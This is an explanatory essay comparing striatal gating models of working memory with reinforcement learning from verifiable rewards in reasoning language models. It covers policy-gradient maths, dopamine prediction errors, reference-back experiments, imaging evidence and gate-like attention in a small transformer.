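# Where the analogy between striatal gating and reinforcement learning over chains of thought breaks down

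## The two learning systems and the comparison between them

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward. An animal or a program acts, sometimes receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that came before a reward. Psychologists first studied the process in animals. Computer scientists later turned it into algorithms, and in the 1990s neuroscientists found that those algorithms described the activity of certain brain cells well.

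Two lines of work have since extended the idea from outward behaviour to thinking. In an influential family of brain models, the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, controls what enters and leaves working memory, the small amount of information a person keeps in mind for the task at hand. This control is called gating, and in these models the striatum learns it from dopamine, a chemical messenger that midbrain cells release. In artificial intelligence, developers reward language models (programs that produce text) for correct final answers, and the models come to write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. In both cases, a step of thinking brings no reward when it happens, but it becomes more or less common depending on the reward that follows. If the resemblance goes deeper, decades of research on the striatum should help predict how reward changes a language model's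 reasoning.

### Policy, baseline and advantage

Suppose a learner sees a letter, either A or B, and can store it or ignore it. A moment later it has to name the letter. If it stored the letter, it answers correctly; otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. A correct answer brings a reward of 1 and a wrong one brings 0.

The learner's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose the learner starts by storing half the time. The average reward is 1 when it stores and 0.5 when it ignores, so its overall average is 0.75. That average can serve as a baseline for judging a single outcome. Many systems learn their baseline from experience, and the part that holds the learned estimate of expected reward is called the critic. The advantage is the outcome minus the baseline, which here is +0.25 for a correct answer and −0.75 for a wrong one.

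Policy-gradient methods change the policy by one basic rule:

Δθ = η · A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, A is the advantage, and η sets the step size. The rule raises the log-probability of the action the learner took when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, in proportion to the advantage. The simplest version dates from 1992, when Ronald Williams named it REINFORCE.

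The letter task needs only one adjustable number, θ, which sets the probability of storing the letter, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for storing and −p for ignoring, or +0.5 and −0.5 at even odds. With η = 1, storing the letter raises θ by 0.125, which takes the probability of storing from 50 to 53 per cent. Ignoring it and guessing wrong raises θ by 0.375, which takes the probability to 59 per cent. Ignoring it and guessing right lowers θ by 0.125, which takes the probability to 47 per cent, the wrong direction. But lucky guesses make up only a quarter of trials, and the average update still raises θ by 0.125 per trial.

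A good baseline makes learning steadier by reducing the variance of individual pushes without changing their average. Here, using the raw reward instead of the advantage leaves the mean push at 0.125 but raises the variance from 0.03 to 0.17.

Most tasks stretch over many steps, with the reward at the end. The critic then estimates the value V(s) of each situation, meaning all the reward still to come from there, with later rewards counting for less. It can compare one estimate with the next before any reward arrives:

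δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and s′ is the situation that follows s. δ is positive when things look better than they did a moment ago. In the letter task, where nothing follows the answer, δ reduces to the reward minus the baseline. Computer scientists call δ the temporal-difference error, and neuroscientists call it the reward prediction error.

### The corticostriatal loop and dopamine

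Nearly all of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, sends excitatory connections to the striatum. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia* (Helie, Chakravarthy and Moustafa, 2013) cites estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 cortical neurons converge on a single striatal neuron. The striatum is part of a group of structures called the basal ganglia. It projects to the group's output nuclei, which project to the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. The thalamus then projects back to the cortex. Anatomists call this circuit a closed loop when the signal returns to the region it came from.

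The output nuclei fire constantly, which inhibits the thalamus. Striatal neurons of the direct pathway inhibit the output nuclei, which releases the thalamus and lets cortical activity through, so modellers label these neurons Go. Neurons of the indirect pathway act through one more inhibitory relay and have the opposite effect, so they are labelled NoGo. The *Basal ganglia* chapter of the online textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience compares Go to a green traffic light, which lets cars pass but does not create them. Go neurons carry D1 dopamine receptors and NoGo neurons carry D2 receptors, so a burst of dopamine strengthens the Go pathway and weakens the NoGo pathway, and a dip does the reverse.

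Researchers disagree about whether the basal ganglia select a single action and block the rest, or promote and suppress many candidate actions by degrees, with the final selection made downstream. Recordings in which Go and NoGo neurons for the same action fire together fit the graded account better. This slightly complicates any comparison with a language model, which picks exactly one token at a time.

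Gating models explain how a circuit for movement can also control working memory. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can keep firing after a stimulus has gone, and this sustained firing is the usual candidate for the physical basis of working memory. Working memory has to resist distraction but take in important new information immediately, and no fixed setting does both. The models solve this conflict with the loop just described, in which a Go signal lets new content into the prefrontal cortex and the old content stays if there is no such signal. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024), an earlier comparison of these gates with the inner workings of a language-model architecture, uses the standard division into input and output gating. Input gating controls whether content enters memory and at which address, while output gating controls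 which stored content guides a response or the next gating operation. The best-known gating model is PBWM (prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia working memory), which O'Reilly and Frank presented in *Making working memory work* (2006) as an actor and a critic that together learn to control the memory. Gating models are still in use, including in Soni and Frank's *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025), where reinforcement learning shapes how the same prefrontal neurons in the network come to store several items.

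*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the claim that dopamine carries the reward prediction error back to animal psychology. Leon Kamin showed that a rat which already expects an outcome after one cue learns almost nothing about a second cue added to it, so learning requires surprise, not just pairing in time. The Rescorla–Wagner model expressed this as an equation, which Sutton and Barto extended in the 1980s from whole trials to moments in time. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) then reported recordings from the midbrain of macaques. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons fired more when a reward, or a cue that predicted one, came unexpectedly. They fired less when an expected reward failed to come and did not respond to a fully expected reward, which is how δ behaves. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*,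 a late reward produces a dip in firing when it was due and a burst when it arrives.

Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the signal causes learning, which recordings alone could not show. They used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during Kamin's procedure, and the rats learned about the redundant cue, which they normally would not.

Dudhabhate and Costa note that signals resembling a reward prediction error are clearest in the neurons that project to the ventral (lower) striatum, whereas gating models place the control of memory mainly in the dorsal striatum. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release in one ventral and one dorsal region in rats. In both, release tracked errors in predicting reward and errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animal. In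 treating dopamine as a reward prediction error, gating models therefore rely on an idealisation of one part of what it does.

### Language models and reward for correct answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the program draws one, appends it and repeats. Almost all current models are transformers, neural networks in which the computation at each position can directly use information from every earlier position. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. Pretraining uses no reward, because the text already contains the correct next token at each position.

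A pretrained model is already a policy in the sense of the letter task. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025), the situation is the prompt plus all tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward in mathematics or programming is a single 1 at the end if a checker can find and verify a correct solution.

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. Developers can elicit one by asking the model to think step by step. A test by Hanna and Corrado shows why this text can help. Eleven small and medium-sized models had to add strings of four-digit numbers, either giving the sum at once or working from a prompt that already contained the partial sums. With the partial sums, accuracy rose for every model, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose from 5 to 96 per cent. The right intermediate text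 therefore makes a rewarded answer far more likely, so reinforcement learning can favour such text. Because the experimenters supplied correct partial sums, the test doesn't show whether a model would find them unaided.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies the policy-gradient rule to such text. The model writes one or more complete responses, called rollouts, to a problem. A program checks the final answers and returns the rewards. Training then raises the log-probability of the tokens in rollouts that did better than the baseline and lowers it in those that did worse. The policy-gradient formula applies unchanged because the log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

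The first open account of the method at the scale of a leading model was *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January of that year. It describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover them, explains that the developers made R1-Zero from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and for keeping to the required format. The algorithm, GRPO, uses the average reward of several rollouts on the same prompt as its baseline. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the developers therefore first trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. They had the resulting model generate candidate answers, kept the best, and trained on these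 together with other material, about 800,000 samples in total. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for what people prefer. R1-Zero is the cleaner case for a comparison with the brain, because the developers didn't train it on examples of reasoning between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

By 2026 the method was standard enough to appear in general textbooks. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) teaches reasoning models in the same course as the classical algorithms for games and robots.

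### The correspondences and where they come from

With both systems in view, the analogy comes down to four pairs.

| Role in learning | Gating models of the brain | Reasoning language models |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Opening a memory gate | Emitting a token |
| Signal that trains the policy | Dopamine, as reward prediction error | Advantage |
| Policy | Striatum | Next-token probabilities of the network |
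| Memory that the action changes | Prefrontal working memory | Context: the prompt and the text so far |

The table is based on the idea that thinking consists of actions that reward can train. This idea is older than reasoning models and arose separately in the two fields.

In neuroscience the idea came from the study of movement. The loops that run through the prefrontal cortex closely resemble those that run through the motor cortex, where the release of the thalamus seems to start a movement. In *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly infer by analogy that the same release in the prefrontal loops could start "cognitive-level actions", including an update of working memory. *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* extends the analogy to learning, so that whatever teaches an animal which movements bring reward also teaches it what to remember. The idea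 also had a philosophical motive. Psychologists had long credited the prefrontal cortex with an "executive" that decides what to think about. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2007) complain in *Towards an executive without a homunculus* that this often amounted to a little man in the head, which a gate that learns from reward makes unnecessary. Still, the step from movement to thought rests on similar anatomy and on models that work, neither of which demonstrates it directly.

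Hanna and Corrado trace the idea in artificial intelligence to the 1980s, when Harry Klopf modelled single neurons as seeking reward and Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple agents. The closest precedent for the present comparison is from 2001, when Peshkin and colleagues gave a learning program extra actions that wrote to an external memory, and the program learned from reward when to use them.

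*Learning to use Working Memory in Partially Observable Environments through Dopaminergic Reinforcement*, by Todd, Niv and Cohen, brought the two traditions together in 2008. It models prefrontal working memory on the external memory of Peshkin and colleagues, which it likens to a shopping list. The model has a few memory slots, and at each moment it either keeps a slot's content or replaces it with the current observation. It learns this choice for each slot by REINFORCE, with the critic's prediction error in place of reward minus baseline. The update multiplies that error by 1 − p for the option chosen and by −p for the option passed over, the same factors as in the letter task.

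### What would count as a breakdown

Learning in the brain looks almost identical to RLVR in Todd and colleagues' model, but this resemblance is easy to overinterpret. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the algorithm. Two systems can be alike in one of these respects without being alike in the others.

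The two systems are most alike in their learning algorithms, but this likeness holds only for a deliberately simplified model of gating. Todd and colleagues arrived at something so close to REINFORCE by removing several components of earlier gating models, including forms of learning that do not depend on reward. The mechanisms that carry out the learning are hardly alike. A transformer uses one large set of parameters for every token, while a brain has loops, receptors and bursts of firing. Todd and colleagues' model has neither the shared parameters nor the biological machinery, since it keeps its preferences in a table.

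The problems overlap less than the shared terms "memory" and "thought" imply. A memory gate is useful when the present scene lacks information the learner needs to act, so the learner must remember it from earlier. A language model given a mathematics problem already has all the information in its prompt. Hanna and Corrado distinguish their account from the work of Peshkin and colleagues on this basis, since a thought in their account changes what the policy will do next and doesn't need to preserve anything. A chain of thought also produces content that was never in the input, such as a partial sum, whereas the gates of Todd and colleagues can only keep or discard what the learner has perceived.

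Most other differences between the two systems would not matter, because a difference in mechanism breaks the analogy only if it changes a prediction about how reward shapes thinking. The fact that one system uses dopamine and the other uses arithmetic in a data centre does not change any such prediction by itself. An example of a difference that does is a learner like the one in the letter task that discards every negative advantage. It still drifts towards storing, but the average push falls from 0.125 to about 0.031, a quarter of its former size, because most of the push came from wrong guesses. A prediction of one learner's speed based on the other's would be badly wrong, and an experiment could detect the difference.

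Both systems should come to repeat the steps that tend to precede reward, but so should anything that obeys the law of effect, which Edward Thorndike formulated from experiments on cats in puzzle boxes. This agreement is therefore no evidence for the analogy. A useful test needs a prediction that follows from a specific feature of the striatal models and that a different reward learner would not share. Results from language models can then support or contradict that prediction.

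## Opening a memory gate and emitting a token as actions

The learner in the letter task had two actions, storing and ignoring, and only one place to store a letter. PBWM has the same two actions but many places to store information. A language model can't choose between storing and ignoring, because it adds a token to the text at every step. Reward can only strengthen or weaken actions that a system is able to take, so the differences between the two sets of actions may lead to different predictions.

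### The gating cycle in PBWM

PBWM divides the prefrontal cortex into stripes, clusters of neurons that it can update or hold independently of one another. Each stripe has a superficial layer, which responds to whatever is in view, and a deep layer, which holds a content by sustained firing. LibreTexts' *The PBWM Computational Model*, a textbook chapter that the model's developers co-wrote, explains how a content passes from one layer to the other:

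1. A stimulus arrives, and the superficial layers take on its pattern for as long as it lasts.
2. In the striatum, each stripe has its own Go and NoGo neurons. They respond to the stimulus and to what the prefrontal cortex already holds.
3. Each stripe also has a single unit that represents the output nuclei and the thalamus together. This unit fires if the stripe's Go activity is sufficiently stronger than its NoGo activity.
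4. Where the unit fires, the deep layer takes on the pattern of the superficial layer, and the old content is lost. Where it stays silent, the deep layer keeps what it had, or stays empty.

The single unit in step 3 represents the output nuclei releasing the thalamus, after which the thalamus and the stripe can excite each other. *Banishing the Homunculus* (Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, 2006) proposes that this excitation switches the stripe's neurons between two stable states, one that maintains content and one that does not.

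In earlier gating models, which had no stripes, a burst of dopamine opened the whole prefrontal cortex at once, which limited memory to a single item. Hazy and colleagues show why one item is too few with the 1-2-AX task. A person watches a sequence of digits and letters and presses the right-hand key for a target. If the last digit was a 1, the target is an X immediately after an A; if it was a 2, the target is a Y immediately after a B. The digit has to stay in memory while the letters change, but a single gate would erase the digit every time it let in a letter. With one stripe for the digit and another for the letter, the network can update the letter without losing the digit.

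PBWM uses separate stripes to maintain information and to let it affect behaviour. The output stripes are usually paired one-to-one with the maintenance stripes. Each output stripe has its own Go and NoGo neurons and stays inactive until its gate opens. A person can thus keep a phone number in mind while doing something else and use it only when it is time to dial. LibreTexts justifies the separation with recordings in which some prefrontal neurons fire during a delay and others fire at the response, while few do both.

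### Two stripes in the reference-back task

In one of the tasks that motivated PBWM, a network had to store two items under separate cues and recall either one on demand. The cues came in unpredictable order, with distractors in between. PBWM learned from reward to put the two items in different stripes and read out the right one, which models without selective gating cannot do. *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* (Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank, 2021) turned this into a task for people, the reference-back-2.

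Participants see one letter or symbol at a time in a coloured frame. On every trial they judge whether it matches the last red-framed item of its category. They must also store the new item as the reference for that category if its frame is red, but not if it is blue.

Suppose one stripe holds the letter O and another holds the symbol %. The first trial in the table is the researchers' own example, and the other two continue it.

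| Item and frame | Letter stripe | Symbol stripe | Read out for comparison | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, red | Replaces O with X | Holds % | O | Different |
| #, blue | Holds X | Holds % | % | Different |
| X, blue | Holds X | Holds % | X | Same |

On the red trial, the letter stripe's input gate opens and the symbol stripe's stays shut. The output gate passes the O on for comparison, and a response gate releases the key press for "different". On the blue trial with #, both input gates stay shut, although the participant has to look at the symbol and respond to it. If # had replaced % in memory, the participant would judge the next symbol against the wrong reference. The correct action is to leave memory unchanged, which a network can learn because opening the gate would reduce its later reward.

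Thirty people took longer to respond whenever a gate had to change its setting from the previous trial. They slowed when they switched between maintaining and updating, when the relevant category changed, and when the response changed. Moving attention from one remembered item to another should also take time, so the delays alone do not show that people have gates. But if attention can handle only one process at a time, changing two settings together should cause a delay equal to the sum of the two separate delays, and the actual delay was shorter. In recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, the signals for the input gate, the output gate and the response appeared in that order, but all three overlapped between about 410 and 470 milliseconds after the item appeared. Both results suggest that the gates work partly in parallel. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank point out that scalp recordings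 cannot show whether the striatum is responsible.

### The token beside the gate

A language model's action at each step is a single token from its vocabulary, which has roughly 150,000 entries in the Qwen2.5 models. Two stripes that can each update or hold allow only four combinations per step.

This difference in number matters less than it seems. Each added stripe doubles the number of combinations, so 18 stripes allow 262,144. Hazy and colleagues estimate that the human prefrontal cortex may have as many as 20,000 stripes. That figure is uncertain because the scale on which gating acts is still an open question, and Hazy and colleagues consider everything from single neurons to the whole prefrontal cortex in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*. But even a small fraction of 20,000 stripes would give the brain more possible actions per step than any language model has.

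The more important difference is that a gating step consists of many separate yes-or-no choices, whereas a token is a single choice among mutually exclusive alternatives. A network with two stripes that opens its gates at random finds the right combination one time in four, and gets three such steps right in a row one time in 64. A language model that drew tokens at random would produce three particular tokens in a row about once in 3.4 quadrillion attempts. PBWM can therefore learn a task like 1-2-AX purely by trial and error, while a language model needs pretraining to make useful tokens likely before reward can select among them.

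Separate choices also let a network try several strategies at once. According to LibreTexts, a network can succeed if just one stripe finds a useful strategy, and it soon learns to rely on that stripe. But a stripe that happens to open at the same time is also reinforced, so the network learns to open it even though it doesn't help. The chapter calls this superstitious gating. Extra stripes also mean more arrangements to explore. In simulations by Soni and Frank, networks that learned to combine similar items in one stripe outperformed networks that had more stripes than items to remember. A language model can't learn superstitious gating within a single step, because it takes only one action there. Useless tokens elsewhere in a rewarded rollout raise a similar credit assignment problem.

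### When and where, or what

Opening the letter stripe's gate is the same action whether it stores an X or an O, because the content comes from the stimulus. An emitted token is itself the content, so writing "X" and writing "O" are different actions. Neither involves choosing a place, because a new token always goes at the end of the text.

If the Go neurons have learned to respond to the red frame whatever the letter, their learning should transfer to letters the network has never seen. The network should store a new letter because the rewarded action, opening the gate, does not depend on the letter. In a language model, reward raises the probability of the particular tokens in the rollout. Whether a token that was not in the rollout also becomes more likely depends on how the network's shared parameters connect it to those that were. Pretrained models often copy unfamiliar words correctly,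 so transfer in a language model would not show that it has anything like a gate. A failure to transfer would be more informative, because a gate that had learned from the frame should not fail on a new letter.

Recent versions of PBWM separate place and content less sharply. Soni and Frank had their network remember the colours of bars at different orientations, and a bar's orientation determined which stripe should store its colour. A separate layer could blend an incoming colour with a similar one already in memory, and the gates could then admit either the blend or the original. Reward therefore influenced what the network stored, as well as when and where. But the gates could only admit or block what another part of the network had prepared, whereas a language model's rewarded actions themselves produce new content.

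The two systems also differ in whether they can remove old content. When a stripe updates, the new content replaces the old. A language model that has written a wrong number can write a correction, but the wrong number stays in the context and can still affect later tokens. Software around a model can delete or summarise old text, but the basic form of RLVR doesn't give the policy an action for this. In a long calculation, a gating network can keep just the current total, while a language model accumulates every total it has written and has to use the right one.

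### Does the striatum open the gate?

The comparison so far depends on PBWM's claim that the striatum controls entry to working memory. Trutti, Sjoerds and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI*, tested this claim with a 7-tesla MRI scanner, which gives a clearer signal from small structures deep in the brain. They analysed data from 35 people doing a simpler reference-back task with one category and two letters, X and O. As before, participants judged and stored the letter when the frame was red, and only judged it when the frame was blue.

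The researchers separated the parts of updating by subtracting activity in one condition from activity in another. For each difference they calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if a region is active than if it is not. They treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence for activity and a factor below about 0.33 as moderate evidence against it.

| Process | Comparison | Bayes factor, left and right striatum |
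|---|---|---|
| Gate opening | Red after blue, minus red after red | 0.20 and 0.19 |
| Gate closing | Blue after red, minus blue after blue | 0.64 and 1.24 |
| Substitution | Extra activity for a different letter on repeated red trials, minus the same on repeated blue trials | 3.85 and 3.29 |
| Updating mode | Red after red, minus blue after blue | 1.94 and 2.23 |

The data for gate opening were about five times more likely if the striatum was inactive than if it was active. For substitution, in which a new letter replaces the old one, there was moderate evidence of activity in the striatum on both sides and in a dopamine-producing region of the right midbrain. Trutti and colleagues conclude that the striatum may help change the content of working memory without controlling the gate.

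An earlier imaging study by Nir-Cohen and colleagues used faces instead of letters and a weaker scanner. According to *Decomposing working memory subprocesses with the reference-back paradigm*, they found that the basal ganglia were more active during gate opening and substitution, but not during gate closing or the updating mode. The two studies' results therefore match on substitution but differ on gate opening. *Self-prioritization in working memory gating* reviews two studies of dopamine in the same task, which also give indirect evidence that the striatum plays a role.

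The negative result for gate opening is weaker evidence against PBWM than it first seems, and Trutti and colleagues caution that their gating comparisons do not fully capture the model's mechanism. In PBWM the gate is closed by default, so it should open on every red trial, including one that follows another red trial. Subtracting those repeated red trials would remove much of the signal the comparison was meant to detect. Only half of the gate-opening trials presented a letter that was not already in memory. The study also had fewer trials than is usual for this task, which may have made a weak signal harder to detect.

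If the gate does open on every red trial, the updating mode is the better test, because it compares trials on which the gate opens with trials on which it stays shut. That comparison gave only weak evidence of activity in the striatum as a whole, although a whole-brain analysis found active clusters in parts of it. The positive result for substitution is hard to interpret. Such a gate would also open for a repeated letter, so the substitution comparison would measure the change of content but not the opening of the gate. The imaging links the striatum to updating working memory, but it has not yet isolated a Go signal of the kind PBWM describes.

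### Graded output and all-or-none updates

PBWM also assumes that each gate is either open or shut, which fits poorly with the view that the basal ganglia work by degrees and leave the final selection to circuits downstream. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience supports the graded view partly by comparing numbers of neurons and muscles. Each half of a rat's brain has only about 30,000 output neurons for some 2.8 million neurons in the striatum. That is still enough to send each of the body's roughly 600 muscles its own graded signal, so the smaller number of output neurons doesn't imply that the basal ganglia narrow many options down to one. The few available recordings from the output neurons show activity that varies continuously with particular movements.

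The anatomy below the basal ganglia fits this view. In *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action*, Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues (2023) describe output neurons that inhibit several specific motor centres, each of which can be released separately. These neurons also branch to the thalamus. The signal returning to the cortex is therefore proportional to the one sent down to the motor centres, according to *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*. If the prefrontal loops work the same way, a stripe might receive a partial push towards updating.

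Go and NoGo may also interact in a less simple way than PBWM assumes. Li and Jin (2023), in *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, recorded and manipulated both pathways in mice trained to choose between actions. The direct pathway had a linear effect on choice, but the effect of the indirect pathway followed an inverted U, so increasing its activity first pushed choice one way and then the other. In PBWM, more NoGo activity always makes a gate less likely to open.

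These findings concern movement, and it is unclear how far they apply to memory. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience reports that activity is more discrete in the lower and inner parts of the striatum, which help maintain goals, than in the upper and outer parts, which control movement. But in primates, the upper and outer parts also connect to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is closely associated with working memory. Even a graded signal could produce an all-or-none update if prefrontal neurons have two stable states, as Hazy and colleagues propose, because only a strong enough signal would replace the old content.

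If striatal activity is graded, the striatum is closer to a language model in one respect. Its activity would correspond to the next-token probabilities, which are also graded, and the update in the cortex would correspond to sampling a single token. The analogy is weaker if the updates can also be partial, because a language model cannot emit part of a token.

### Learning to do nothing

A gating network can learn to leave its memory unchanged, whether its gates are graded or discrete. In the 1-2-AX task, a letter such as C is a distractor, and storing it in the wrong stripe would erase something useful. Under PBWM, the network should learn from reward to keep its gates shut for C, and dopamine should affect this learning.

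Hazy and colleagues describe a then-unpublished drug experiment that tested the prediction in healthy volunteers. Participants looked for an A followed by an X and ignored other letters. A low dose of haloperidol, which the researchers took to increase bursts of dopamine, improved the updating of relevant letters but not of distractors. When the rule changed and the old targets became distractors, participants on haloperidol had trouble ignoring them, as if they had learned too well to open the gate for those letters. The experiment supports the idea that dopamine trains what people let into memory. It also shows a limit on the transfer predicted earlier, since a gate trained on particular letters will not adjust immediately when their meaning changes.

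A language model has no direct equivalent of keeping the gates shut. It can end its response, but that stops all further writing and protects no content in particular. A developer could add a blank token to the vocabulary and let reward determine when the model uses it. But each blank would still take up a position in the text and give the model another full round of computation. Blanks also wouldn't protect anything, because earlier text remains in the context whatever the model writes next.

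The two actions may be most alike when the model leaves something out. If a mathematics problem includes an irrelevant price, a model could learn from reward not to mention it in its chain of thought, much as a gating network learns not to store C. An experimenter could add irrelevant facts to a set of problems and count how often the model uses them before and after RLVR. A decline would fit the gating account, but it would also fit any learner that repeats rewarded behavior. A stricter test would be to train the model on problems with irrelevant prices and then try it on problems with irrelevant dates, to see whether it had learned to ignore irrelevant facts in general or only to avoid certain words.

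Even then, the model's answer could depend on the price without the chain of thought mentioning it, because the price remains in the prompt and the network can use it in computing every later token. To test for this, the experimenter would also have to compare the model's answers with and without the irrelevant fact.

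## Limited, gated memory and attention over a long context

An irrelevant price in a prompt can affect an answer thousands of tokens later because a transformer reads its context through attention. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, several attention heads each compute a query, a key and a value from this vector. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant to the current position. A position's key determines how strongly it matches other positions' queries, and its value is the content those positions receive from it.

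To read, a head compares the query at the current position i with the key at every position j up to and including i. It then turns the comparisons into weights:

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the sum runs over all positions m up to i, so the weights add up to one. The head multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results, applies another linear step, and adds the output to the residual stream at position i.

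Suppose that the attention score q · k / √d is 4 for one relevant token and 0 for all others. Next to two irrelevant tokens, the relevant one gets 96 per cent of the weight. Next to 1,000 irrelevant tokens, it gets 5 per cent, and its score would have to rise to about 10 to restore its share. The relevant token is still in the context, but the head now reads mostly irrelevant content. A transformer has plenty of storage within its context window but a limited amount of attention weight to divide among the tokens.

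Storage is the first limit on a gated memory, and common estimates put human working memory at three or four items. PBWM loses whatever it does not gate into a stripe, so it makes much of its selection when it writes, often before it is clear what the task will require. Output gating selects again at reading, but only from what was stored. A transformer's attention selects at reading, when the question is already in the context. Gated memory and attention should therefore respond differently to a surprise question. If reward had always depended on letters and an experimenter suddenly asked about a symbol, a well-trained gating network would have to guess, while a transformer could still retrieve the symbol.

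### Gates inside a small transformer

In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo, Frank and Pavlick tested whether a transformer would develop something like gates if a task required them. They rewrote the reference-back task as text. Each step consists of an instruction ("store" or "ignore"), the name of one of two memory registers, a symbol, and the answer "same" or "different". The instruction replaces the coloured frame in the original task, and the register name replaces the item's category.

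The model had two layers with two attention heads each, without the other processing blocks of a normal transformer. It trained on 100,000 sequences of ten judgements. Always answering "different" would be right about 66 per cent of the time, and the best shortcut the researchers tried reached 80 per cent accuracy. The model they chose for analysis reached 100 per cent.

The model's first layer combined the instruction, register and symbol of each step into the vector at the symbol's position, and the second layer built its keys from these vectors. Keys from "store" steps received 86.8 per cent of the second layer's attention, while keys from "ignore" steps received 0.4 per cent. Keys that matched the register in question received 92.5 per cent, and the others received 3.3 per cent.

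To test whether the keys caused this pattern, Traylor and colleagues changed a "store" to an "ignore", ran the model on both versions, and copied only the affected keys from the altered run into the original one. Attention moved away from the item every time. They then did the same with queries, changing which register the current step referred to. Attention moved to the item in the other register, and the answer changed to match. No change to a query made the model attend to an ignored item. The keys worked like input gates and the queries like output gates.

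The match with input gating is incomplete, because a stripe also erases its old content when it updates. In a transformer, an older item's key cannot reflect the arrival of a newer item, since each position computes its key only from itself and earlier positions. If a register has received two symbols, both have keys marked as stored, and the model has to pick the later one when it reads. Even a transformer with gates therefore has to do part of what PBWM does at writing when it reads.

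Models could also do the task well without gates. The researchers trained 20 more models from different random starting points, and all of them scored at least 94 per cent. Five reached 100 per cent, and three of those quickly reached perfect scores on both patching tests. Many of the other fifteen failed the patching tests, with scores as low as 49 per cent, so they probably used another strategy.

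Results from a model this small are weak evidence of how a large language model handles a long document, and the experiments did not include more registers or new symbols. The bigger problem for the comparison with the striatum is that the model learned by next-token prediction, with the correct answer supplied at every judgement, so it had no reward and no need to explore. Gate-like attention can evidently arise from the demands of a task alone, so finding it in a reasoning model would not show that reward produced it.

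### Letting an item in and giving it a role

Recent experiments on people suggest that human input gates may also control something narrower than entry into memory. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* (Kessler and Verschooren, 2025) starts from a conflict between PBWM and response times in the one-category reference-back task. PBWM keeps its gates closed by default, so people should find it easier to switch back to ignoring letters than to start storing them. But several studies with short pauses between trials found the opposite, and studies with longer pauses found no difference.

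Kessler and Verschooren ran two experiments, with 20 and 39 people, in which the pause lasted either one second or four. Switching to blue-framed trials, where the letter should not be stored, was harder only after the short pause. The effect came from cases in which people answered "different" twice in a row. In those cases in the second experiment, switching to a blue trial slowed responses by 412 milliseconds after a short pause and 156 after a long one. Switching to a red trial slowed them by 124 milliseconds after a short pause and 86 after a long one.

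Their explanation is that attending to a letter to judge it is enough to bring it into working memory, even on a blue trial. The person then has to remove it, which takes up to about a second. If another blue trial with the same letter comes before then, the leftover copy speeds up the response, and switching looks slow by comparison. In this account, gating controls whether the letter becomes the reference, rather than whether it enters working memory.

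An earlier experiment by Kessler's group fits this distinction. When people had to remember a single letter, they responded faster on trials that required an update than on trials that did not. But when they had to remember two letters and which frame each belonged to, updating slowed them down. The explanation is still tentative because Kessler and Verschooren developed it from their own results, and response times do not measure striatal activity.

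If they are right, human working memory is a little more like the small transformer than PBWM suggests. An ignored letter enters working memory but lacks the role that would let it guide later comparisons, much as an ignored symbol stays in the transformer's context under a key that no query matches. Unlike the transformer, the person soon removes the letter.

### Trading precision for quantity

Removal matters because human working memory is so small, though psychologists disagree about why. Slot theories assume a fixed number of slots, each holding one item precisely. Resource theories assume a shared resource that can cover any number of items, but with less precision for each as the number grows. Soni and Frank show that a network with stripes can behave either way, depending on what it has learned from reward.

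In the basic version of their model, two stripes have to store two, three or four coloured bars. One stripe receives each colour unchanged, and the other receives the blending layer's output. The network later receives one bar's orientation and has to report that bar's colour. Reward rises as the reported colour gets closer to the true one, and a report that is too far off brings a penalty.

With two bars, the network came to favour the precise stripe slightly. With three or four, it increasingly favoured the blending stripe, and it guessed less often than a network that could not blend. The advantage appeared when the bars not being asked about had similar colours. Blending two greens, for instance, frees a stripe for a red bar, which the network can then recall precisely. Blending therefore causes small errors on some items but lets the network remember more items. This increases reward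 only because the network gets partial credit for a close answer; if only an exact colour earned reward, a blended green would be worth no more than a guess.

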